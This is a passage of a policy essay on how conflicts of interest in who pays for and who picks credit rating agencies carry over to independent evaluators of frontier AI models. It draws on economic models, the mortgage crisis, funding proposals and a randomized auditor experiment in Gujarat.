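Becker and Milbourn explain their finding by reputation. Careful ratings cost an agency money and sometimes customers, which it can earn back only through profitable business later. If it expects to lose some of that business to a rival, it has less reason to protect its reputation. They think ratings shopping, in which an issuer seeks several ratings and uses only the most favourable, mattered less here. Moody's and S&P rated nearly every taxable corporate bond sold to the US public, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company could not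 hide a bad rating.

Competition can also improve quality. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which the arrival of a second agency improved the quality of insurance companies' ratings, and other research that found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Investors indirectly pay those analysts, whose short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Competition seems more likely to help when the paying customer wants accuracy and mistakes show up quickly.

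### When inflating a rating pays

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models the reputation argument. An issuer asks an agency to rate an investment, which may be good or bad. The agency studies it, receives an imperfect signal of its quality and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it chooses to publish that rating. No issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so an agency that finds a bad investment earns nothing if it reports honestly but can collect the fee by calling the investment good. If the investment then defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency's ratings from then on.

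Let *f* be the fee, *R* the future profits the agency would lose and *q* the chance that investors catch it. The agency inflates when

*f* > *q* × *R*.

In the full model, *q* is the probability that the investment is bad, given the agency's signal, multiplied by the probability that a bad investment defaults.

Suppose an agency can earn a $1 million fee by inflating a rating, but has a 10 percent chance of being caught and losing $8 million in future profits. The expected loss is $0.8 million, so inflating leaves the agency $0.2 million better off on average. If the chance rises to 20 percent, the expected loss is $1.6 million and the agency does better by rating honestly. The break-even chance is 12.5 percent. An agency with principles might stay honest even at 10 percent, but the research on moral seduction suggests that its analysts might inflate ratings without noticing.

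Trusting customers make inflation more attractive because they raise the fee an issuer is willing to pay. Some investors in the model are sophisticated and see through a rating that is always good. The rest take every rating at face value. Let *α* be the trusting share. Without a rating, the issuer can sell one unit to every investor and earn *V*₀. With an inflated rating, it can sell two units to each trusting investor, at a margin of *V*ᴳ per unit, while sophisticated investors stay away. The most it will pay for the inflated rating is the difference:

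2*αV*ᴳ − *V*₀.

If *V*ᴳ is $5 million and *V*₀ is $6 million, the issuer will pay up to $1 million when 70 percent of investors are trusting and up to $2 million when 80 percent are. A $2 million fee exceeds the agency's expected loss of $1.6 million, so the agency inflates the rating again, despite the 20 percent chance of being caught.

A competitor can have a similar effect by reducing the future profits a rating agency stands to lose. If the competitor would take half of them, the expected loss at 20 percent falls to $0.8 million, and inflating a rating for a $1 million fee is profitable again. But the competitor may also force the fee down, which reduces the incentive to inflate.

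| Case | Fee | Future profits | Chance of being caught | Expected loss | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1m | $8m | 10% | $0.8m | Inflating |
| Better detection | $1m | $8m | 20% | $1.6m | Honesty |
| More trusting customers | $2m | $8m | 20% | $1.6m | Inflating |
| Competitor halves future profits | $1m | $4m | 20% | $0.8m | Inflating |
| Competitor halves the fee as well | $0.5m | $4m | 20% | $0.8m | Honesty |

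In a two-period version of the model, competition's effects on fees and future profits cancel out, and two agencies inflate ratings under the same conditions as one. Bolton and colleagues' case against competition therefore rests mainly on ratings shopping, because a second agency gives the issuer another chance to get a good rating and withhold a bad one. They don't conclude that monopoly is always better, since two honest agencies produce more total benefit than one that inflates ratings.

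### The mortgage boom and what reform left alone

Bolton and colleagues expect ratings to be most inflated in a boom, when defaults are rare and investors check less. The American mortgage market from about 2004 to 2007 fits that description. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on each pool in layers called tranches. Holders of the junior tranches took the first losses, which allowed a senior tranche to earn AAA even when the loans had gone to "subprime" borrowers with weak credit. If an agency refused the top grade, the issuer could redesign the tranches and ask again.

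The business was lucrative and came from few customers. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of the business. An analyst at one of the main agencies wrote in April 2007 that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Bolton and colleagues cite studies that found that agencies adjusted their models' results, usually upward, and rated large issuers more favourably. In one of the studies, ratings were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the explanation that some sectors gave the work to whichever agency required the smallest cushion against losses for its highest grade.

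The agencies began downgrading these securities in large numbers in 2007, and many AAA products collapsed over the next year. People still disagree about how much of the failure was due to fees. S&P's president told Congress that its historical data and assumptions had led it to badly underestimate how severe events would be, which is a claim of error, not bias. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model and finds that, even among mortgage securities, those with higher ratings had lower default rates over ten years.

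This is a fair defence of the ranking, but the ranking can be correct even if the grades are far too generous. If 10 percent of AAA securities and 40 percent of BBB securities defaulted, the order would be right, but the AAA grade would still be useless to a pension fund that needed near-certainty. Rules that tie capital to a grade also depend on its level, so they fail too when grades are too generous.

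In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers of structured products would pay before the analysis began, whatever the result. In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still keep a bad rating private. Bolton and colleagues therefore also want to require publication of every rating an issuer commissions. An agency sure of its fee may also skimp on the analysis, so they want a regulator to check its methods.

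The SEC barred rating agencies from selling consulting services related to their ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules and created an SEC office to examine the agencies every year. A plan to assign agencies at random never took effect.

Issuers still pay for ratings. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* reports that some debt secured on AI data centres now gets AAA ratings, and that lending tied to the AI boom will test whether the agencies stand firm. Ratings of private credit, which is lending outside banks and public bond markets, have also caused open disputes. In May 2026 the European agency Scope Ratings sent the EU's markets regulator press reports of what one headline called a "public brawl" over these ratings (Scope Ratings, 2026).

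### How far AI evaluation resembles credit rating

Manheim and co-authors consider it critical to draw on other fields when designing audits for a new one. But the rating agencies worked in two quite different markets, and AI evaluation has more in common with the market for mortgage securities than with the one for ordinary corporate bonds.

Many companies sell bonds, so a rating agency can usually offend one without losing much income. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, fewer than the dozen arrangers who dominated subprime deals, and each returns with every new model. An evaluator with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

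An agency can rate a corporate bond from the company's published accounts, even if the company objects. It could not do this with mortgage securities, because issuers could withhold the loan data. Anyone can test a released AI model, but outsiders cannot inspect its training records or test a model still in development unless the developer lets them. Unsolicited evaluations of AI are therefore possible, but they cover less than an unsolicited bond rating does. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing and what becomes public.

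**Official reliance.** The Illinois audits will apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Connecticut lets companies use a successful verification in court. Such laws create demand for evaluations much as financial rules created demand for ratings. Illinois's requirement guarantees auditors work even if their findings are harsh, but Connecticut's legal benefit for passing gives companies a reason to look for a lenient verifier. Fazeli's study suggests that companies would still have this reason if someone else paid for the verification.

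AI evaluators get less feedback on their verdicts than rating agencies do. Bond payments have set dates and a missed payment is public, but there is no date by which a verdict that a model is acceptably safe must prove right or wrong. The dangerous ability may never be used, or harm may come from a later version, so nobody can say whether the evaluator was wrong. If the chance of being caught were only 2 percent, the expected loss in the earlier example would be $160,000, and any larger fee would make inflation profitable. Some errors do come out quickly, since outsiders can repeat many capability tests within days of a release. Feedback on bond ratings can also be slow, because agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature.

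The model assumes an agency that maximises profit, but METR is a non-profit that takes no fees from AI companies. Read literally, *f* is then zero, and METR never has a reason to inflate its findings. A weaker analogy holds if *f* stands for continued access and invitations, although nobody has measured how strongly those influence a non-profit's findings. Commercial firms such as Accenture are also entering the field, so the comparison with rating agencies may fit better once the Illinois audits begin.

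*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff a strong auditing system. By Becker and Milbourn's reasoning, this shortage could protect honest evaluators for a while, since they can count on future work and a company that dismisses one may struggle to replace it. The shortage could also tempt governments to license weak firms.

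### Whether a bad audit is worse than none

In July 2026, Keller Scholl argued in Transformer, an AI policy publication, that audits may give false assurance. Bolton and colleagues' model shows how this could happen. Without a rating, investors in the model cautiously buy one unit each. When an agency inflates its ratings, sophisticated investors learn nothing and stay out, while trusting investors buy two units each of something that may be bad. Total benefit is lower than with no agency. A hospital might be in the trusting investor's position if it used an AI model for decisions about patients because an auditor had approved it, when it would otherwise have run its own trial or waited.

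Even an honest evaluator can give false assurance if its tests are weak, because it could miss a danger and still make customers less careful. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

In the same model, investors are better off with a single truthful agency than with none, which is a reason not to abandon audits altogether. The harm depends on how often evaluators are wrong and how literally people take their verdicts. A letter grade encourages literal reading because it reduces a long analysis to a symbol that a fund manager can apply without thinking. Kalkar and colleagues instead propose tying each finding to a particular version of a system and a stated use, listing what the evaluator did not examine, and requiring a fresh review when the system changes. The hospital could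 then see whether anyone had tested the AI model on decisions about patients.

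## Choosing who pays for an AI evaluation

A funder who can withdraw its money from an AI evaluation has some influence over the result. That influence is strongest when the funder also chooses the evaluator, as bond issuers choose their credit rating agencies. The six main sources of funding can be combined.

| Who pays | What it protects against | What it leaves open | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
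| The evaluated company | A shortage of money | Leniency towards a paying client | Anthropic, which pays Accenture |
| Users, investors or insurers | Pressure from the company | People who use findings without paying for them | Egan-Jones, the rating agency that investors pay |
| Philanthropy | Commercial pressure | Donors' shares and opinions, and gifts that stop | METR |
| Taxpayers | Dependence on companies and donors | Political pressure and budget cuts | The UK AI Security Institute |
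| A voluntary pool | Dependence on one company | Companies that leave or never join | Clothing brands that fund factory inspections |
| A compulsory levy | Companies that refuse to pay | Lobbying against the fee or the law behind it | The US regulator of auditors |

### Direct payment: Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, which is not the same as a $1 billion fee to Accenture.

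Anthropic does not present direct payment as the ideal, and conceded in the announcement that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company will fund the work itself while maintaining that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet. Anthropic (2026) had already taken this position in June, when its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for lawmakers, called for government or pooled funding that would keep evaluators financially independent of any given developer. In October Anthropic listed financial independence from the evaluated company among an evaluator's requirements, and by that standard its own agreement with Accenture is at best a stopgap.

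Accenture has ties to Anthropic beyond the fee. Stanciuc points out that it already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. A finding that Claude is unsafe would raise awkward questions about Accenture's use of it and the advice Accenture sells. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks that evaluators and AI companies have no other significant business together, and it is hard to see how this agreement could meet that condition.

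Since 2002, American law has barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise forbid IVOs to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. But such a ban would not cover Accenture's tie through Claude Code, where the evaluator is the customer. A rule for AI would also have to cover what evaluators buy from the companies they evaluate.

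Accenture's size gives it some protection. Even if Anthropic paid it the whole $1 billion, at $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3 percent of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But the people who run the account have more to lose than the firm does. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, which was well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue but mattered far more to the Houston office that handled the audit.

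Anthropic could fairly argue that its models needed outside scrutiny before Congress or its competitors would have set up a fund. That is a good reason to start with direct payment, but the terms should still be strict. A published five-year contract that Anthropic could not cancel after a harsh report would remove much of the pressure on the evaluator, and it would not require a new law.

A company can pay for a review without deciding whether it happens. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can require a financial firm to undergo an independent review by a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the regulator may appoint the reviewer itself. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar power for AI, but note that lawmakers would have to define what triggers a review.

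### Customers, donors and taxpayers

People who rely on an evaluation's findings usually want the truth, which is a good reason to charge them for the evaluation. But they can use published findings without paying, and some want flattering ones, as Fazeli found among investors in risky bonds.

Insurers are the most promising payers of this kind. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars. Insurers pay the claims when a car protects its passengers poorly, so an inflated score would cost them money. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie's funding plan for AI evaluation, published in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, draws on an older example. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the inspection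 bodies that now test products ranging from cars to medical devices.

AI is harder to insure than boilers, because a boiler explosion damages one site and insurers can estimate how often explosions happen. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI's risks could be systemic and global, and argue that premium discounts for evaluated companies would work only with clear liability laws. If nobody can make a developer pay for the harm its model causes, the developer has little to insure and the insurer has little reason to fund a test. Business customers could still demand evaluations, and The Decoder reports that customers and insurers who require audits might push AI companies towards outside oversight without a government mandate.

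**Philanthropy** has paid for much of the field so far. It lets METR refuse fees from AI companies and can support work that no company would buy. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, raised $7.5 million for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits. The Decoder reports that some of the money came from employees of AI companies, who in Brundage's words "know where the bodies are buried". AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so these donors may have the same mixed interests as other donors who own part of a developer.

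Donors can damage an evaluator's credibility even if they never interfere. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and has long funded work to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Bak-Coleman also criticises career ties, such as those of Page Hedley, chief executive of the evaluation group Guidelight, who previously advised OpenAI and ran the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. These ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong, but an evaluator whose donors all share one view of AI will struggle to convince people who reject that view, and switching to better-behaved donors who share it would not help.

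Taxpayers already fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. With a public budget, an evaluator doesn't depend on companies or donors for money, and Anthropic suggested in its June framework that government evaluators might eventually replace private ones. But Kalkar and colleagues warn that governments cap salaries and restrict spending, which makes it harder for an evaluator to compete with AI companies for staff. They also object in principle to making taxpayers pay. Companies profit from their products and know most about the risks, but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. Making companies pay for verification puts the cost on those who create the risk.

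### Pools that companies join by choice

A pooled fund collects money from many companies, and a separate administrator pays the evaluators, so no evaluator depends directly on the company it is testing. The Tech Policy Press plan would set up such a fund, called the "AI Assessment Fund". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers that already has a smaller AI Safety Fund, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would select and pay the evaluators and move them to a different company after a set period.

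Each company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The top companies each spent between $19 billion and $100 billion in 2025, so their contributions would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million each. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund would grow as companies built more data centres, so evaluators would not have to ask for more money every time models became harder to test.

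The formula has two weaknesses. A developer that rents its computing power may count the rent as a running cost rather than capital spending, so it would contribute less than an equally large rival that builds its own data centres. The fund could also become dependent on one company. If one company spends $100 billion and four others spend $19 billion each, the first contributes $50 million of an $88 million fund, or 57 percent. Capping each contribution at 30 percent of the total would reduce the first company's payment to about $16 million, but the fund would shrink to about $54 million.

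In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit and oversee AI auditing firms and assign them to audits. Companies would opt in to a fee that funds the system and helps new auditing firms enter the market. Because auditors would get their work from the clearinghouse, they would have little reason to win favor with the companies they audit.

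Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under public supervision because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Their clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it would share some of that weakness. A bigger problem is that developers could choose whether to join and pay the fee. Careful developers have good reasons to join, but careless ones could stay out. Congress could make membership more valuable by giving companies that pass an audit some legal protection. As in Connecticut, this would give companies a reason to seek a lenient auditor, although neutral assignment would make one harder to find.

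A voluntary scheme can still bind its members once they join. Clothing brands that sign the International Accord, an agreement on safety in garment factories, pay sliding-scale fees towards its secretariat and national programmes. Kalkar and colleagues like the sliding scale but note that the Accord, too, relies on brands choosing to sign.

Another way to hold a company to its promise is to have it pay in advance, as Meta did for its **Oversight Board**, an outside body that hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta placed an initial $130 million, meant to cover six years, in an irrevocable trust, so it could not take the money back. Kalkar and colleagues describe two further protections. The trust's own legal entity, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must consent before a member's contract ends early.

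These protections let the board contradict the company that paid for it. In 2021 it upheld Meta's suspension of Donald Trump but criticised the company for making the suspension indefinite, a penalty that Meta's rules did not provide for. The trust still depends on periodic top-ups from Meta, and the board could not continue for long without them. Meta can withhold the next payment even though it cannot take back earlier ones. An AI evaluator could reduce this risk by having several developers pay into the same trust instead of relying on one.

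### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for a levy. A law would make AI companies pay in advance, let the authorities pursue unpaid fees and require a reserve. It would also need rules for refunds, unspent money and insolvency. Companies that adopt AI tools made by others would contribute as the system expanded to cover them.

Under the plan, a designation body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator would collect the fees, assign IVOs to evaluations and pay them. The administrator would sit within the designation body but have its own governance, which would exclude AI companies and IVOs. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and an independent auditor would publish an annual audit of its accounts.

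Fees would depend on the expected work, including the number of model families, how much they change, the access required and the complexity of the assessment. This is fairer than charging everyone the same, but each factor gives companies something to argue about. In Buterin's terms, a few broad bands would leave less room for hidden favours than a long formula. The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

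1. **Core verification** pays for ordinary evaluations and the monitoring that follows them.
2. **A protected reserve** pays for repeat tests, responses to incidents and retesting. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto this work.
3. **Shared methods and new entrants** covers training, proficiency tests and reusable methods, through open grants with a time limit.
4. **Public reporting** pays for collecting findings and publishing them in aggregate.
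5. **Administration and oversight** covers the fund's own running costs, including security, appeals and financial audits.

The second account deserves special protection because a repeat test might embarrass the company or the first evaluator, so each may prefer to spend the money on something else. The third account could also prevent a few established evaluators from getting all the work, which would matter in a field with so few qualified people.

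Payment would follow milestones. For example, a $2 million evaluation might pay $600,000 when the evaluator finishes collecting data, $600,000 when it delivers evidence that others can inspect, and $800,000 when it submits the final assessment. The evaluator would earn the same total whether the system passed or failed. Kalkar and colleagues also rule out extra pay for finding more failures, since that would only reverse the bias. To earn the payments, the evaluator must use certified staff and keep to its approved plan.

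Under this arrangement, a company that dislikes an evaluation could delay the first payment by handing over data slowly. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, and the contract should count a documented refusal of access as completing the milestone. They also want to keep the findings from the administrator, in case knowing them affects its impartiality. But confirming that an evaluator followed its plan is difficult without seeing any of its results, so the designation body would probably have to check this and tell the administrator only whether to pay.

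The plan borrows from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to oversee auditors. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay it an "accounting support fee" or face legal action, and the SEC approves its budget. The PCAOB's predecessor, the Public Oversight Board, relied on voluntary funding from the accounting profession. This let the profession withhold money for investigations it didn't want, and in 2000 it refused to pay for special reviews of whether audit firms were obeying the independence rules.

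The PCAOB's fee solved that problem but left others. The fee pays for inspecting auditors, but companies still hire and pay the auditors, so Kalkar and colleagues' fund would go further than the PCAOB model it follows. Secure funding also did not stop staff from moving to the firms they had inspected. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty in a settlement that covered the leaks. A legislature can also repeal a levy. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped that provision.

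American drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products since 1992, another precedent that Kalkar and colleagues cite. The agency still decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with the industry first, which gives the companies a regular chance to bargain over how their reviewer works. A permanent levy with a fixed formula would give AI companies fewer such chances, though it would be harder to correct if the formula proved wrong.

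### Joint funding by opponents

The Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution, gets its funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the worldwide motor vehicle industry. The two have often opposed each other in disputes over pollution rules, so each has reason to watch for bias towards the other. A research committee and a review committee assess projects independently of the sponsors and of each other, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

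The institute's best-known test concerned the Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993. The study followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, it found a death rate 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The EPA relied on the study when it proposed limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the Harvard researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

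Harvard instead asked the Health Effects Institute, which the car industry helped to fund, to organise an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which checked the data against original records, repeated the analysis and then tried other statistical methods and possible explanations. Much of industry had attacked the original study's finding, but in 2000 the team reported almost the same result. It also found that the link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education.

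AI evaluators face a similar dispute over evidence they cannot publish. Companies and their critics could jointly fund a body that examines the confidential records behind a contested finding. One committee would choose the researchers, and another would review their work.

Joint funding suits important questions that can wait, such as whether a common test for dangerous abilities works, better than a decision due next week. The reanalysis appeared three years after the EPA set its particle limits in 1997, and a decision on releasing an AI model could not wait that long. The reanalysis also did not end the political argument, and in 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the underlying data. Joint funding also requires opponents who both want an answer. If the government and the developers both want a model released quickly, their interests would not offset each other.

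### When the largest payer leaves

To compare gifts, trusts and levies, suppose an evaluator spends $50 million a year. Its largest payer provides 40 percent, or $20 million, and four others provide $7.5 million each. After a harsh report, the largest payer leaves at the end of the second year.

**Voluntary gifts.** The evaluator's income falls to $30 million in the third year. A reserve of $10 million would cover the gap for six months, after which the evaluator would have to replace the money or cut its budget by 40 percent. The possibility of losing the payer could affect the evaluator long before the payer leaves. If the evaluator's director thinks a harsh report will raise the chance of that loss by 25 percentage points, the expected cost of publishing is $5 million a year, a quarter of the payer's $20 million gift.

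Suppose all five payers put five years' money, $250 million in total, into an irrevocable trust at the start. Ignoring interest, $150 million remains when the largest payer leaves, enough for three more years at full size. The evaluator can publish its harsh report in the second year without risking its budget until the sixth. By the fifth year, however, it needs the payers to renew, and the largest one's next contribution is worth $100 million, so the evaluator may be much more cautious than it was in the second year.

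Under a compulsory levy, the company cannot leave just because it dislikes the report, and it still owes $20 million a year. If it refused to pay, the $10 million reserve would cover six months while the authorities pursued the debt. If the company went bankrupt or stopped developing AI, the administrator could divide the full cost among the other four. Each would then pay $12.5 million instead of $7.5 million, and might well start lobbying for a smaller budget. If the payers persuaded the legislature to repeal the levy, the evaluator would lose the entire $50 million.

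| Funding | Available in year 3 | Available in year 6 | How a payer can apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gifts | $30m | $30m | Leaving at any time |
| Irrevocable trust | $50m | $30m, unless the largest payer renews | Refusing to renew |
| Compulsory levy | $50m | $50m, unless the law changes | Lobbying to cut or repeal the levy |

A levy is the best way to fund evaluations that the law requires, because a company should not be able to defund an evaluation it must undergo. But a levy needs a legislature willing to pass it and keep it, which no designer can count on. Until a levy is in place, several companies could fund a trust on better terms than in the example. If five companies each contributed 20 percent of the annual budget, and their five-year commitments expired in different years, no more than $10 million of that budget would be up for renewal at once. A company angry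 about a recent report might also have to wait years before it could leave.

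## Choosing who picks the evaluator

A company that chooses its own evaluator can get a flattering result even if every evaluator is honest. Funding rules alone don't prevent this. Even if a pooled fund pays all evaluators the same fee, a company that can choose among them will tend to pick the one it expects to give the most favorable result. Someone else has to make the choice, and they need a way to match evaluators' expertise to the capability being tested.

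### How choice biases honest scores

The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp describe the problem in credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). In their model, every rating agency gives an unbiased estimate of an asset's quality, but the estimates differ because quality is hard to estimate. The issuer sees the estimates and chooses which to publish, so published ratings are too high on average even though no agency has inflated its estimate.

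The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose *n* evaluators each measure a model whose true safety score is *θ*. Evaluator *i* reports

*s*ᵢ = *θ* + *σz*ᵢ,

where *z*ᵢ is a random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and *σ* is the typical size of an error in points. Each evaluator is right on average. If the company publishes only the highest score, its average is

*θ* + *σc*ₙ,

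where *c*ₙ is the average of the largest of *n* errors.

With two evaluators, the larger error equals half the sum of the two errors plus half the gap between them:

max(*z*₁, *z*₂) = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/2 + |*z*₁ − *z*₂|/2.

The sum averages zero, but the gap averages more than zero because it cannot be negative. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations. The published score is too high by half of that on average, or about 0.56 standard deviations.

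For any number of evaluators,

*c*ₙ = *n* ∫ *z* *φ*(*z*) *Φ*(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*.

Here *φ*(*z*) is the density of the bell curve at *z*, and *Φ*(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the other errors fall below *z*. The factor *n* appears because any of the evaluators could have the highest score. A spreadsheet can approximate the answer with *Φ*⁻¹(0.5^(1/*n*)), from the CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic*. For three evaluators, this gives 0.82, while the exact value is 0.85.

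The table applies this to a model whose true score is 70, where the pass mark is 75 and the typical error is 4 points.

| Evaluators tried | Average excess, in standard deviations | Average published score | Chance of a published pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 72.3 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 73.4 | 28% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 74.7 | 43% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 76.2 | 67% |

A company that tries ten evaluators will usually get a pass it can publish, even if its model deserves to fail. A company gains a similar advantage when it submits several private versions of a model to a leaderboard and publishes only the best result.

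The excess grows with *σ*, which is why Skreta and Veldkamp expected more ratings inflation for complex assets, where agencies disagree more. They also concluded that more competition between agencies would increase it. AI evaluators can disagree widely too. In an August 2025 report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that the lack of technical standards leads assessors to design their tests differently and makes results hard to compare. If evaluators share some of their errors, the company gains less by shopping around. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, the excess for five evaluators falls from 1.16 to 0.82 standard deviations. This offers little reassurance, though, because shared errors mean all five may be wrong together.

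Requiring companies to publish every evaluation they commission would remove this bias, but it would not stop them from choosing a lenient evaluator. Suppose five evaluators differ in strictness but are accurate on average. A company that knows their reputations can hire the most lenient one, commission a single report and publish it in full. Its score will still be too high, by an average of 1.16 times the standard deviation of strictness.

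A lottery brings the average bias back to zero, although a particular company may still draw a strict or lenient evaluator. Drawing two evaluators and publishing their average score reduces the effect of luck. In the example, this lowers the typical error from 4 points to 2.8.

### What random assignment did in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting industrial plants to commission yearly environmental audits. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes air and water samples, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution control board. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most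 common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery placed 233 of the plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

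- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

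Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning those plants' auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Airborne particles: auditor's reading just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
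| Airborne particles: back-check just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59 percent over it. Auditors had apparently made up readings just low enough to pass. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but the 39 percent in the table shows that auditors still favoured readings just under the limit.

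In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the change wasn't due to better auditors.

Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely moved, probably because the board rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent where the plant was only slightly over. The size of the reduction is less certain than the fall in false reports, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account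 for part of it. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

This experiment can't show how much random assignment contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. There is some separate evidence on pay. When accuracy bonuses began, the pollution reported by auditors under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. However, the bonuses began for all of these auditors at once, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

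Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the measurements. Back-checks do less good if plants still hire the auditors, because a reputation for leniency still helps auditors get work. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the tests may not do them, no matter how the board assigns auditors.

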